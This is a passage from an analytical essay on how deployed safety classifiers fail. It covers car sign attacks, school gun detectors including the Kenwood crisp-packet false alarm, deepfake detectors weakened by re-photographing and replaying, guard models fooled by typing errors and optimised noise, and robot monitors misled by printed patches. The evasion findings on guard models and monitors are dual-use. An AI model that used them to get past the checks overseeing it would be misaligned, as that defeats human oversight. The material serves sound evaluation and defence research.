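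Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and trusted the camera even when its radar detected nothing. Requiring the sensors to agree would stop the car from reacting to false signs, but it would also make the car ignore a real hazard that one sensor had missed. Nassi said, "Mitigating phantoms comes with a price." Charlie Miller, then head of vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, disagreed, saying that lidar, which measures distance with lasers, would not have been susceptible to these attacks and that cars equipped with it had solved the problem. The researchers had not tested cars with lidar. Miller's argument is persuasive for a phantom pedestrian, which has no depth for a laser to measure, but weaker for a printed sign, which is as solid as a real one.

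### The rule that turns scores into action

Safety classifiers that watch video also need a rule for combining frames, and the choice of rule decides which error is easier to provoke. Imagine that a gun detector scores a visitor at five points along a corridor, and that an attacker can change the result at any one point with a probability of 30%. If the points are independent, three possible rules give these results:

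| Rule for an alert | Attacker hides a gun | Attacker causes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A gun at any one point | 0.2% | 83.2% |
| A gun at three points or more | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| A gun at all five points | 83.2% | 0.2% |

Every row uses the same detector and attack. The first rule works like the cars' memory: a single detection is enough, which makes hiding very difficult and false alarms easy to cause. The last rule does the reverse. Operators who worry mostly about missing a gun would choose the first rule and would have to accept that pranksters can trigger false alarms.

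The middle row resembles the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed for cars. It brings both risks below 30%, but only because the attack fails more often than it works at each point. A majority vote makes the more likely outcome at each point even more likely overall, so if the attacker succeeded 70% of the time at each point, both risks would rise to 83.7%. Links between the points weaken the effect of every rule, as they do on the road.

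The rule has the same effect on ordinary mistakes. If a detector wrongly reports a gun in 1% of harmless views, the first rule would raise a false alarm for 4.9% of visitors. A school therefore can't learn much from a vendor's error rate for single frames until it also knows how many detections trigger an alert and how far apart they must be.

A filter for uploaded photographs checks each picture only once, so a hiding attack has to work on just one image rather than throughout a car's approach. If the service allows repeated attempts, they favor the attacker. An attack that gets a forbidden picture through 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Limiting repeated uploads or keeping a record of earlier refusals would help the filter in roughly the way memory helps the car.

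### Reassurance or warning

The study of the four cars supports two opposite readings. The reassuring one is that laboratory success rates for hiding attacks greatly exaggerate the danger to finished products. The researchers properly printed the three most promising published attacks, which failed in 28 of 30 cases. The cars had no known special defence, and a memory designed for ordinary driving may be a large part of why the attacks failed.

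In its press release, UC Irvine (2025) chose the other reading, announcing that cheap stickers could make signs undetectable to some cars and make non-existent signs appear to others. Ningfei Wang, the lead researcher, said in the release that the memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign. At the time, the claim about false signs rested on the calculation, since the team's own car tests covered only hiding signs. Eight months later, Ma and colleagues directly supported the claim with the 97% they measured on two cars.

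The reassuring reading seems right in the narrow case where someone prints a published hiding pattern and hopes it works on a car they have never tested. It is much less convincing against an attacker who adapts the pattern to the system, given how much the simulated violations rose after a redesign. It also doesn't apply to the one car on which two patterns worked every time. Manufacturers sell the same software in many thousands of cars, so a pattern that works on one may well work on the rest.

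Neither reading transfers directly to safety classifiers, because the way a car stores a detected sign is a design choice. A gun detector that processes each frame separately, or alerts only after detecting a gun in several frames, would have different weak points even if it contained the same network. To apply the car results to such a detector, its operator would need the vendor's alert rule and recordings of people walking all the way past the camera, in order to measure, rather than assume, how detections in different frames are related.

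## False alarms from weapon detectors in schools

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a possible gun in the hand of Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was eating crisps with three friends after football practice. Reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police still came and handcuffed the teenagers. The case is relevant to the argument from ordinary degradation because nobody was trying to fool the detector.

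### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
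| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The four students sued in November 2026. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their complaint, which describes at least six police cars and eight officers, several with guns drawn, and alleges that one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert." The officers ordered the students to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon.

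The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), which represents the students, alleges in *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* that the software reported a 90% probability of a gun and that school officials knew it regularly produced false alerts. According to the complaint, officials also had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

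Omnilert maintains that its product worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. The district also defended the alert process but acknowledged problems with how staff handled the cancellation. It retrained administrators, and after the lawsuit it stood by the detector, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

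Omnilert's defence makes sense if the system ends when the company hands over an alert. For the students, the system also included the principal's phone, the call to the precinct and the officers. A test of the detector alone would have recorded a false alarm, and a test that also covered the district's review would have recorded a success, but neither would have predicted the police response.

### What set off the alert

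Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published its investigation of the case in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, it found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to the crisp packet. He was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson explained the alert somewhat differently, saying that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. Matthews reports that the inspector general also listed the object's reflective properties among the causes.

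If the lighting mattered, the error arose partly from how the camera captured the scene, and the same boy with the same bag might not have set off an alert at noon. Finding out would require filming the same pose with and without a shiny bag, in different light. The explanations offered after the event can't separate these causes.

The inspector general found no racial bias. According to the Banner, the reasoning was that the software doesn't use a person's race or gender and analyzes only moving objects. Allen's grandfather was not convinced, and that reasoning alone shouldn't settle the question. A detector that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes with some people than others, for example if its cameras record less contrast between a dark object and a dark hand. Checking for bias would require comparing false alarm rates between groups.

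### Why the cancellation failed

Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the Kenwood alert and forwarded it. The district's reviewers then recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert, 11 minutes before the principal reported it to the school's officer.

The principal received the original alert because the district sends alerts to other staff "for awareness purposes" while its safety officials decide what to do. Fifteen people received this alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that anyone doing this on a phone could overlook the separate text saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal told investigators that they noticed that text only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

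The district could send alerts to principals only after its reviewers have confirmed them. At Kenwood, that would probably have prevented the police response. In a real shooting, it might leave a principal two fewer minutes to lock the doors.

Sending every alert to many people also creates more chances for a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 15 recipients mistakenly reports one in 10,000 cancelled alerts to the police. After 2,000 cancelled alerts, the district should expect about three mistaken reports. Reducing the detector's false alarms would reduce these human errors too, even with the same staff.

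Reviewers had already rejected the alert, but by the time the first officer arrived, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Such errors are hard to reverse because the district loses control over the notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in Omnilert's app, and train school executives and police twice a year. Investigators had heard that administrators were trained before the system went live, but nobody supplied attendance logs to confirm it.

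The students' lawyers go further in *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's web page about the case. They want cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system. They also want dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone and to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. These proposals seem well matched to what went wrong, because a check at dispatch could catch the mistake even if the next principal had been retrained but forgot the procedure under pressure.

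### Why a rare error can happen every day

The district has said that Omnilert uses more than 7,000 cameras, and the inspector general put the number at 9,500. Take a hypothetical system with 7,000 cameras that scores one image from each camera every second for eight hours:

7,000 × 28,800 seconds = 201.6 million decisions a day

If only one decision in ten million is a false alert, the system still produces about 20 a day. Few laboratory tests are large enough to measure an error that rare. A vendor that tested a million harmless images might well see no false alarms.

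Whether most alerts are false depends on how often a real gun appears, which statisticians call the base rate. Let N be the number of decisions a day, f the rate of false alerts per decision, g the average number of real guns that come into view each day, and s the share of those guns the detector catches. If each gun it catches produces one alert, then:

Share of alerts that are real = sg / (sg + fN)

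Suppose that a gun comes into view somewhere in the district once every ten days, so g is 0.1. That figure is invented too. Over ten days, the formula gives:

| False alert rate | Real guns caught | False alerts | Expected real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | All | 202 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | Half | 202 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 million | All | 20 | 1 | 4.7% |

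In the first row, the detector never misses a gun and makes only one mistake in ten million decisions, yet 99.5% of its alerts are false. The lawsuit's allegation that more than 99% of Baltimore County's alerts were false positives could therefore be true of a detector that is very accurate on single images. It could also be true of one that misses half the guns, because fewer than 1% of alerts are real in both of the first two rows, so a record of false alerts provides almost no information about how many guns a detector misses.

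According to the inspector general's figures, as reported by Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that then went to the district over two years required police notification. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than one flag in 2,500 led to a call to the police. Matthews points out that this isn't quite an error rate, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

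The Banner says that staff received thousands of alerts. If they received at least 2,000, and these were the 4% that Omnilert passed on, the software must have flagged at least 50,000 objects, or roughly 70 a day. The company's reviewers evidently screen out most of these flags, and a product that sent them all straight to schools would be close to unusable.

Given these numbers, if scores as high as the alleged 90% were typical of the alerts the district received, 90% can't have meant that nine in ten showed a real gun. A model's score is a reliable probability only if somebody has checked it against outcomes where the model is used, with guns about as rare as they are there. A principal who reads "90%" on a phone can't tell whether anyone has done this.

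### Waiting for several frames to agree

An operator can reduce false alerts by requiring the system to detect a gun in several frames before it alerts anyone. The benefit is limited because errors in successive frames are not independent. A bag held at an angle that makes it look like a gun will look nearly the same a second later. If the errors were independent, three in a row from the same camera would happen about once in 14 billion years in the hypothetical district, but no real detector improves that much.

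Suppose instead that each of the 20 daily false alerts begins with one wrong frame, and that after any wrong frame there is a 50% chance that the next repeats the error. Requiring three in a row then leaves five false alerts a day (20 × ½ × ½). For the misses, suppose that the detector recognises a real gun in 80% of frames, and that these frames are independent:

| Rule for an alert | False alerts a day | Misses a gun in view for 3 seconds | Misses a gun in view for 10 seconds |
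|---|---|---|---|
| Any one frame | 20 | 0.8% | Almost never |
| Three frames in a row | 5 | 48.8% | 4.4% |

The stricter rule removes three-quarters of the false alerts but misses nearly half of the guns that appear for only three seconds. It also delays every correct alert by at least two seconds. Real misses would also cluster, since a gun half hidden by a sleeve may stay that way, so the one-frame rule's miss rate would be higher than 0.8%.

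These numbers are invented and may not resemble Omnilert's settings. A stricter rule might not have helped at Kenwood, because someone sitting and eating crisps can hold the same pose for several seconds.

A one-frame rule can also make appearing attacks easier than hiding attacks. None of the accounts of the school cases describes anyone attacking a detector, so they are evidence about ordinary errors and their consequences, not about how often people try to cause errors.

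### A detector that reads Wi-Fi

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had trouble with a detector that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) describes a pilot that its organisers expected to include 15 school districts. The detector, Wi-AI, is made by CurvePoint, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Sensors near the school's entrances measure how people and their belongings change the path of Wi-Fi signals, and a model checks the measurements for patterns it associates with concealed weapons.

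By November 2026, Hempfield had switched off its CurvePoint weapon detector. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the detector had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, replied that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency".

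Even 95% accuracy might have been unworkable. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless students, a school of 2,000 would have about 100 false alarms every morning. Accuracy is also a poor target when so few students carry guns, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about nearly every student.

Hempfield went back to its walk-through detector and will get a refund, but it remains open to testing the technology again. The pilot served its purpose, and no police drew their guns. The result isn't direct evidence about cameras, but it suggests that lenses and lighting aren't the only reasons detectors are hard to move into busy buildings.

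### The guns nobody counts

In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a student at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school had Omnilert's software, which issued no alert before the shooting began. A survivor sued the company and the installer in May 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* reports that Omnilert has said the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading. It also reports that the complaint accuses the company of not adequately disclosing how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit the product. These allegations remain unproven.

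If Omnilert is right about the distance, a school needs to know which parts of its buildings the detector can cover. Even with seven thousand cameras, there may be large areas where a person can see a gun on the recording but the software can't recognise it.

Detectors have also found real weapons. Education Week (2026) reports that Nashville police arrested a student in March 2026 after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in a backpack. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where a detector identified six real firearms. But we can't calculate a miss rate from these successes and one terrible failure, because nobody knows how many guns passed the sensors unnoticed.

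No published account of these cases includes an independently measured miss rate, so schools rely heavily on what vendors tell them. Another vendor, Evolv, settled Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had misrepresented the effectiveness of products it marketed to schools. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to change its marketing. It offered 65 districts the chance to cancel their contracts, and five asked to do so.

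Airport security offers a better model. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes undercover audits in which investigators try to carry simulated weapons or explosives past the screeners. The investigators know how many they brought, so they can count the misses, and the audits test the staff as well as the machines. A school district could run a similar test with a replica gun in an empty building, provided it warned the police first.

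## Content filters on photographed, re-recorded and noisy material

A gun detector processes only what its cameras record, but a content filter receives both original files and material captured by a camera or microphone. One user uploads a picture, another photographs that picture on a laptop screen, and a third plays a voice message aloud near a listening device. Whether premise 5 holds depends on the kind of filter. Researchers have directly measured how capture affects detectors of synthetic media, which label pictures or speech as genuine or AI-generated. For filters that look for violence, hate or threats, nearly all the evidence comes from digital files.

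### Generated pictures, printed and photographed

Someone checking a picture in a newspaper or on a street poster often has no original file and has to photograph or scan it. Turning a printed or displayed digital image back into a file this way is called re-digitisation. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how re-digitisation affects detectors of AI-generated images.

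RRDataset has 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures, mostly of subjects such as war, disasters and politics. The researchers re-digitised them in four ways, in roughly equal numbers: scanning a colour printout, photographing a printout, photographing a screen and photographing a projected image. A photograph of a generated picture still counts as generated. The researchers also made a second set of copies by sending every picture through messaging and social media services two to six times.

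They tested 17 detectors, nearly all of which they had fine-tuned on part of RRDataset, and 10 general-purpose models that they simply asked for a verdict. After re-digitisation, 16 of the 17 detectors caught fewer fakes. The exception had caught only 17% of the original fakes, so it had little to lose. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Fakes caught: original files | Fakes caught: shared online | Fakes caught: re-digitised | Real pictures passed: re-digitised |
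|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.52% | 92.82% | 64.34% | 96.22% |
| DIRE | 89.72% | 90.34% | 1.42% | 98.89% |
| DNF | 90.62% | 90.98% | 0.05% | 99.98% |
| SAFE | 98.29% | 0.88% | 2.29% | 98.82% |
| AIDE | 78.95% | 74.72% | 76.04% | 83.13% |
| GramNet | 81.34% | 79.49% | 79.45% | 62.02% |
| GPT-4o (general-purpose) | 96.30% | 79.41% | 69.23% | 76.92% |

The detectors DIRE and DNF still worked on pictures that had been repeatedly shared online, which compresses and shrinks them, but missed almost every fake after re-digitisation. A developer who had tested them only on compressed files would have concluded that they were robust.

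The benchmark's overall score hides this failure because it averages the three conditions, putting DIRE at 79.42%, slightly above AIDE at 78.42%. On re-digitised pictures alone, DIRE is right 50.2% of the time, about the same as guessing, and AIDE is right 79.6% of the time.

Most of the new errors are misses, possibly because a photograph of a generated picture has the same kinds of lens blur and sensor noise as any other photograph. If a detector relies on fine detail left by image generators, photographing the picture can weaken that detail and cover it with the marks of a real camera. Accuracy at one threshold can't show whether the information is gone or the scores have only shifted. If the scores have shifted, a new threshold would recover some of the fakes.

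Li and colleagues think AIDE held up because it uses features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with descriptions. These features represent what a picture shows more than its fine texture, so they should survive being photographed. This is plausible, but CLIP features alone are evidently not enough, since UnivFD, which also uses them, went from catching 64.79% of fakes to 36.15% after re-digitisation. GramNet, which analyses texture, still caught almost as many fakes as before, but the share of real pictures it wrongly flagged rose from 25% to 38%.

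The 192 human participants also did worse on re-digitised pictures, judging 55.0% of them correctly, compared with 69.2% of the originals. Guessing would have given 50%. So capture removes or disguises some visible clues too. After seeing two extra example pictures, the participants judged 67.0% of the re-digitised pictures correctly in a second round of tests, though some of that improvement may have come from practice.

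A similar hint helped general-purpose models less. Telling GPT-4o to concentrate on a picture's content and ignore the marks of sharing and re-digitisation raised its accuracy on re-digitised pictures from 73.08% to 78.58%, still far below the 95.67% it reached on originals with the same instructions.

### Synthetic voices, played and recorded again

The equivalent for sound is to play a synthetic voice through a loudspeaker and record it. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Müller, Kawa and colleagues did this with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Their dataset, ReplayDF, contains 132.5 hours of speech in six languages, half of it genuine and half from four speech synthesisers. They re-recorded the genuine speech too, so a detector couldn't succeed just by detecting re-recording.

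The researchers tested six open-source detectors, and all did worse on the re-recordings. The best, W2V2-AASIST, had an equal error rate (EER) of 10.6% on the original files and 24.8% on the re-recordings. They then retrained this design on five other datasets. The best retrained version had an EER of 4.7% on files and 18.2% after re-recording.

As with pictures, the extra errors were misses. This is how often the retrained detector was right about each kind of speech, with a last column for a version that the researchers had also trained on simulated echoes:

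| Source of the speech | Original files | Re-recorded | Re-recorded, after training with echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark (synthetic) | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS (synthetic) | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 (synthetic) | 100.0% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 (synthetic) | 100.0% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Genuine speakers | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

A threshold chosen for the re-recordings would recover only about four of the 17 percentage points of accuracy that the detector lost. At its original threshold, its overall accuracy fell from 94.7% to 77.7%. The EER of 18.2% means that the new threshold would raise accuracy to about 81.8%. The rest of the loss comes from the detector giving synthetic and genuine speech more similar scores.

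Training with echoes lowered the EER to 11.0%, still well above the 2.2% that the same version achieved on files. Even 11.0% may be optimistic, because Müller and colleagues simulated the echoes with room impulse responses from ReplayDF's own recording set-ups. A detector in use would have to handle audio from rooms and loudspeakers that nobody had measured.

When the researchers added three kinds of artificial noise to the original files, the detector's accuracy on each synthesiser changed by only −2.3 to +3.1 percentage points. They conclude that playback removes the traces the detector depends on, while added noise does not. Testing the detector on digital files with added noise would therefore have missed the problem. Lower-quality recordings did tend to fool the detector more, but the correlation was moderate (0.42 or 0.51, depending on the measure of quality).

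Re-recording can make a detector too strict as well as too lenient. In some older training datasets, the synthetic speech has different background noise from the genuine speech, and Müller and colleagues warn that a detector can learn to treat poor sound as a sign of a fake. It may then flag every re-recording, including those of real people. Operators can't assume which error will increase without testing their own detector.

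Both studies tested safety classifiers, so they support premise 5 for detectors of synthetic media more directly than road-sign experiments could. The tested models are mostly research models, though, and a commercial detector might do better. The damage required no optimised pattern or access to the detector, so the results are stronger evidence for the argument from ordinary degradation than for the argument from adversarial examples, even though a fraudster could re-record a voice on purpose.

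### Faint traces and visible harm

Capture probably does much less damage to filters for harmful content than to detectors of generated images, so it would be a mistake to apply these error rates to them. A detector of generated images may depend on detail that nobody can see, but a picture of a stabbing still shows a stabbing after somebody prints and photographs it. The training pictures for harmful-content filters also include many ordinary photographs, which already contain blur and sensor noise.

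UnsafeBench, a 2024 benchmark by Qu and colleagues, tested seven open image safety classifiers on digitally altered versions of pictures they had labelled correctly. With a small amount of random noise added, every classifier was still right at least 94% of the time. The researchers then replaced the random noise with noise optimised against each classifier, under the same limit on how far any pixel could change. Under the most effective of three such attacks, the five conventional classifiers were right at most 0.3% of the time. The other two, built on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, were right 16% and 46% of the time on real-world pictures.

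Harmful-content filters share the basic weakness of the models studied in physical attack research, at least when an attacker has white-box access and can submit a file. However, the optimised changes were faint and nobody printed them, so many might not have survived being photographed without further preparation.

The random-noise result is limited evidence of how filters handle photographed or re-recorded material. The voice detector in the ReplayDF experiments was also almost unaffected by noise, but it missed between a third and three-fifths of the re-recorded fakes. Unlike random noise, printing and photographing a picture tilts it, changes its colours, adds glare and often leaves part of a desk or a screen's frame around it.

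Classifiers may also be less accurate on harmful images that a person would easily recognise. Qu and colleagues took 17 photographs of sexual or violent content that three conventional classifiers could recognise, and made 153 variations in the style of an oil painting or as a grid of smaller pictures. They discarded any variation that no longer showed the same content. The classifiers were still generally less accurate when the style was stronger or the grid was larger. Photographing a screen changes a picture less than turning it into an oil painting does, but it also alters how the picture looks without altering what it shows.

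Some harmful content is also small. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful pictures that both GPT-4V and Q16, a popular conventional classifier, had classified as safe, and some of the symbols they missed were tattoos. The caption on a hateful meme or the text in a screenshot of a threat can depend on strokes a few pixels wide. A camera photographing the screen from across a room may blur those strokes away, as it would blur a printed chequerboard. I expect capture by a camera to reduce a filter's accuracy only slightly on large, plain scenes and considerably more on captions, small symbols and screenshots.

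These filters also make many mistakes on digital files, which makes it harder to estimate how much harm capture does. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with the labels of two people, who had marked 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe. The classifiers matched the human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the pictures. An operator using the weakest one would have trouble telling errors caused by capture from its usual errors.

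Nobody seems to have published a test of a guard model, or of an older harmful-content filter, on real photographs of screens or prints. UnsafeBench used digital files and excluded 2,786 of the 12,932 pictures collected, mainly because nobody could tell whether they were safe, for reasons that included blur and unreadable text. Excluding them is sensible when scoring a classifier, but it removes some of the pictures that most resemble a poor photograph of a screen or print.

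RRDataset can't fill the gap as it stands, because Li and colleagues used a safety filter to remove unsafe pictures from most of the generated set. As an easy first check, researchers could still run a violence filter on the original and re-digitised copies of its real news photographs of war, and count how many results change.

### From speech to transcript to text filter

Many filters for speech never process the sound itself. A speech recogniser writes a transcript, and a text filter scores the transcript. If x is the recording, R the recogniser and G the text filter, the score is:

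score = G(R(x))

G receives only R's output, so it can't recover a word that R has lost. These invented examples show what can happen:

| Spoken words | Transcript | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll kill him tonight" | "I'll call him tonight" | Miss |
| "I'll kill him tonight" | "I'll kill Tim tonight" | Correctly flagged |
| "I'm going to shoot the wedding" | "I'm going to shoot" | False alarm |

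Which words are wrong therefore matters more than how many. Suppose a verdict depends on two particular words, and each is wrong independently at the rates given earlier for ordinary speech (4.5% on clean files and 15.4% in simulated rooms). Both words are then correct 91% of the time on clean files and 72% of the time in simulated rooms. A good text filter can often infer the meaning from the other words, so the actual loss may be smaller.

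Text filters can be surprisingly sensitive to small errors. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 models at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Thirteen were guard models and two were versions of a general-purpose model. The researchers used 100 plainly unsafe requests and 100 safe ones, and put one typing error into each keyword. These are results for a mixture of common typing errors:

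| Guard model | Unsafe requests missed: original | Unsafe requests missed: with errors | Safe requests flagged: original | Safe requests flagged: with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| MD-Judge | 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 50 |

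Most of the models missed more unsafe requests. The Granite Guardian models appear robust on unsafe requests, but the smaller one flags half of the safe requests (last column). Testing only unsafe requests would therefore have led to choosing the model that blocks the most harmless users. Based on this and similar tests, Bassani and Sanchez suspect that these models treat badly formed English as unsafe regardless of its meaning.

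Typing errors are an imperfect substitute for transcription errors. A typing error leaves most of a word's letters in place, while a speech recogniser usually writes the wrong word, correctly spelt. Transcription errors could therefore cause more misses, because if "kill" is transcribed as "call", nothing in "I'll call him tonight" looks like a mistake. They might also cause fewer false alarms from models that react to odd spelling. Typing errors are probably closer to the mistakes software makes when reading text from a blurred photograph. The test also put an error in every keyword, which a recogniser would do only on a very bad recording.

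*AudioGuard* (Kang et al., 2026) tested the spoken route more directly. One branch of its guard model transcribes the speech and scores the text, while the other checks the sound itself for gunfire, screams, a child's voice or the voice of a public figure. Rules then combine the two results, so the system can, for example, block a public figure's voice only when the words are also misinformation.

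To prepare the text branch for transcription errors, the researchers converted written training examples to synthetic speech and transcribed it back into text. This raised the branch's accuracy on their main speech test from 90.2% to 93.6%, removing about a third of its errors. The improvement shows that transcription loses some information even from clean synthetic speech, and that training can make up for part of the loss.

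Mixing background noise into the speech lowered AudioGuard's accuracy from 83.2% to 79.3%, so it made about a quarter more errors. Of two general-purpose models used as judges, Gemini 3 fell from 35.7% to 35.5% and GPT-Audio from 28.9% to 27.4%. An answer counted as correct only if both the voice and the content were right, and these two models often failed to identify the speaker, so their low scores don't mean that they usually failed to recognise harmful words. On content alone, Gemini 3 scored 93.4%, almost the same as AudioGuard's text branch.

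Because of that double requirement, the noise result also doesn't show whether noise damaged the transcript or the recognition of the voice. The researchers added the noise with software, using ten background recordings, so the speech never passed through a room. Given ReplayDF's results, a drop of four points under added noise is weak evidence of how the system would perform on speech played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone.

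Even a perfect transcript would leave out background sound, which can show that speech is harmless. *AOR-Bench* (2026) pairs harmful-sounding speech with background audio that makes it harmless, to test whether audio models refuse too much. For example, a shouted threat might be part of a video game, but a text filter would receive only the threat and could treat it as real. A model that works directly on sound could make the same mistake if noise suppression removes the background first.

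### What developers of voice models measure

The GPT-4o system card of 2024, cited earlier for anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and poor audio weakened the model's safety behaviour, shows how this chain works in a product. OpenAI ran its existing text moderation model on transcripts of what users said and what GPT-4o answered, and blocked some output on that basis. The evidence about noise concerned GPT-4o's own behaviour, not the filter, but a bad recording could weaken both at once, which would make the filter less useful as a second safeguard.

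OpenAI also saw weaker safety behaviour when GPT-4o was interrupted while speaking, whether on purpose or by accident. The company gave no rates for any of these effects, so outsiders can't tell how common they were.

The GPT-4o system card reports that the model avoided unsafe output in 95% of text tests and 93% of audio tests. But OpenAI made the audio by running the written tests through a speech synthesiser, and it acknowledged that this might not represent background noise or several people talking at once. In the last phase of testing before release, 65 outside testers used the iPhone app, which presumably exposed the model to real microphones and rooms. They may have found problems that the synthetic tests missed, but the card doesn't report error rates for this phase.

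Later documents describe more capable safeguards but do not establish how well they work on noisy material. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) reports that classifiers monitor live sessions and can halt a conversation. It gives benchmark gains for reasoning and instruction following, but no miss or false alarm rates for the classifiers, in quiet or in noise.

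The GPT-Live models, which OpenAI released in July 2026, listen continuously, even while they are speaking. This makes interruptions a normal part of conversation, which might reduce one of the weaknesses found in 2024. Continuous listening also gives background speech and echoes more chances to reach the model. As noted earlier, OpenAI's tests of these models can't isolate a microphone's effect on a safety classifier. Measuring how a noisy kitchen affects the safeguards would require playing the same requests in a quiet room and in the kitchen, and scoring the classifiers separately from the model's replies.

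## Robots that read their surroundings, and their monitors

Premise 5, that deployed safety classifiers resemble the models researchers have tested, is hard to judge for robots. Researchers have mostly attacked the model that moves the robot rather than the monitor that is supposed to stop it. The few direct tests of monitors were mostly done in simulation.

### From picture to movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, describe the process in three stages, which in simplified notation are:

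a = A(R(V(o), ℓ))

Here o is the camera image, ℓ is the instruction, and V is the vision encoder, a network that turns the image into a list of numbers. R is a reasoning step, which some models lack. A outputs the action a, the movement of the arm and gripper. R and A get information about the scene only from V's output, so if a pattern on the table distorts that output, neither can use the original image to correct it.

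A planner works at a higher level. It is a vision-language model that takes a picture and a command, such as "sort the fruit", and writes a list of steps for other software to carry out. Because the plan is text, a person or another model can check it before the robot moves.

A monitor can check the image, the plan or the movement:

| Position | What it can check | What may get past it |
|---|---|---|
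| Image | Hazards in view, picture quality | A pattern that looks harmless but misleads the robot's model |
| Plan | Whether the steps are safe and match the command | A sensible plan for a misread scene |
| Movement | Speed, joint limits, collisions | A smooth, permitted movement towards the wrong object |

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guard models at the image and plan stages. All its attacks altered the instruction, so the results don't show how these guards perform when the scene is misleading.

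A monitor that checks the robot's movements can stop a dangerous action even if every earlier check has failed. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that large models may be too slow for this job and that overcautious monitors stop the robot needlessly. Stopping may also not be enough. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a full mug, which may first need somewhere to put it down.

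### Printed patches and robot arms

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who had information from inside the VLA model but had to design one fixed patch from only the opening frames of a task. In simulation, when the attacker had 30 frames to work from, the robot failed between 72.8% and 90.7% of the time, depending on the type of task. With ten frames, the range was 33.4% to 83.2%. Compressing the camera images lowered the average failure rate only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring them lowered it only to 80.2%.

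The researchers then printed patches and tested a real arm on two tasks, with 50 trials per condition. The patches raised the failure rate from 28% to 88% on one task and from 42% to 92% on the other. Each patch had to work throughout the arm's movement, but it stayed in place and roughly faced an overhead camera, so the trials provide little evidence about a robot that drives around a building.

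The physical trials also had no ordinary printed pattern as a control, so some of the failures might have occurred with any unfamiliar object in view. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the robot model's failure rate rose from 23.5% with no patch to 39.5% with a plain patch, and to 100% with a patch optimised with full access to the model.

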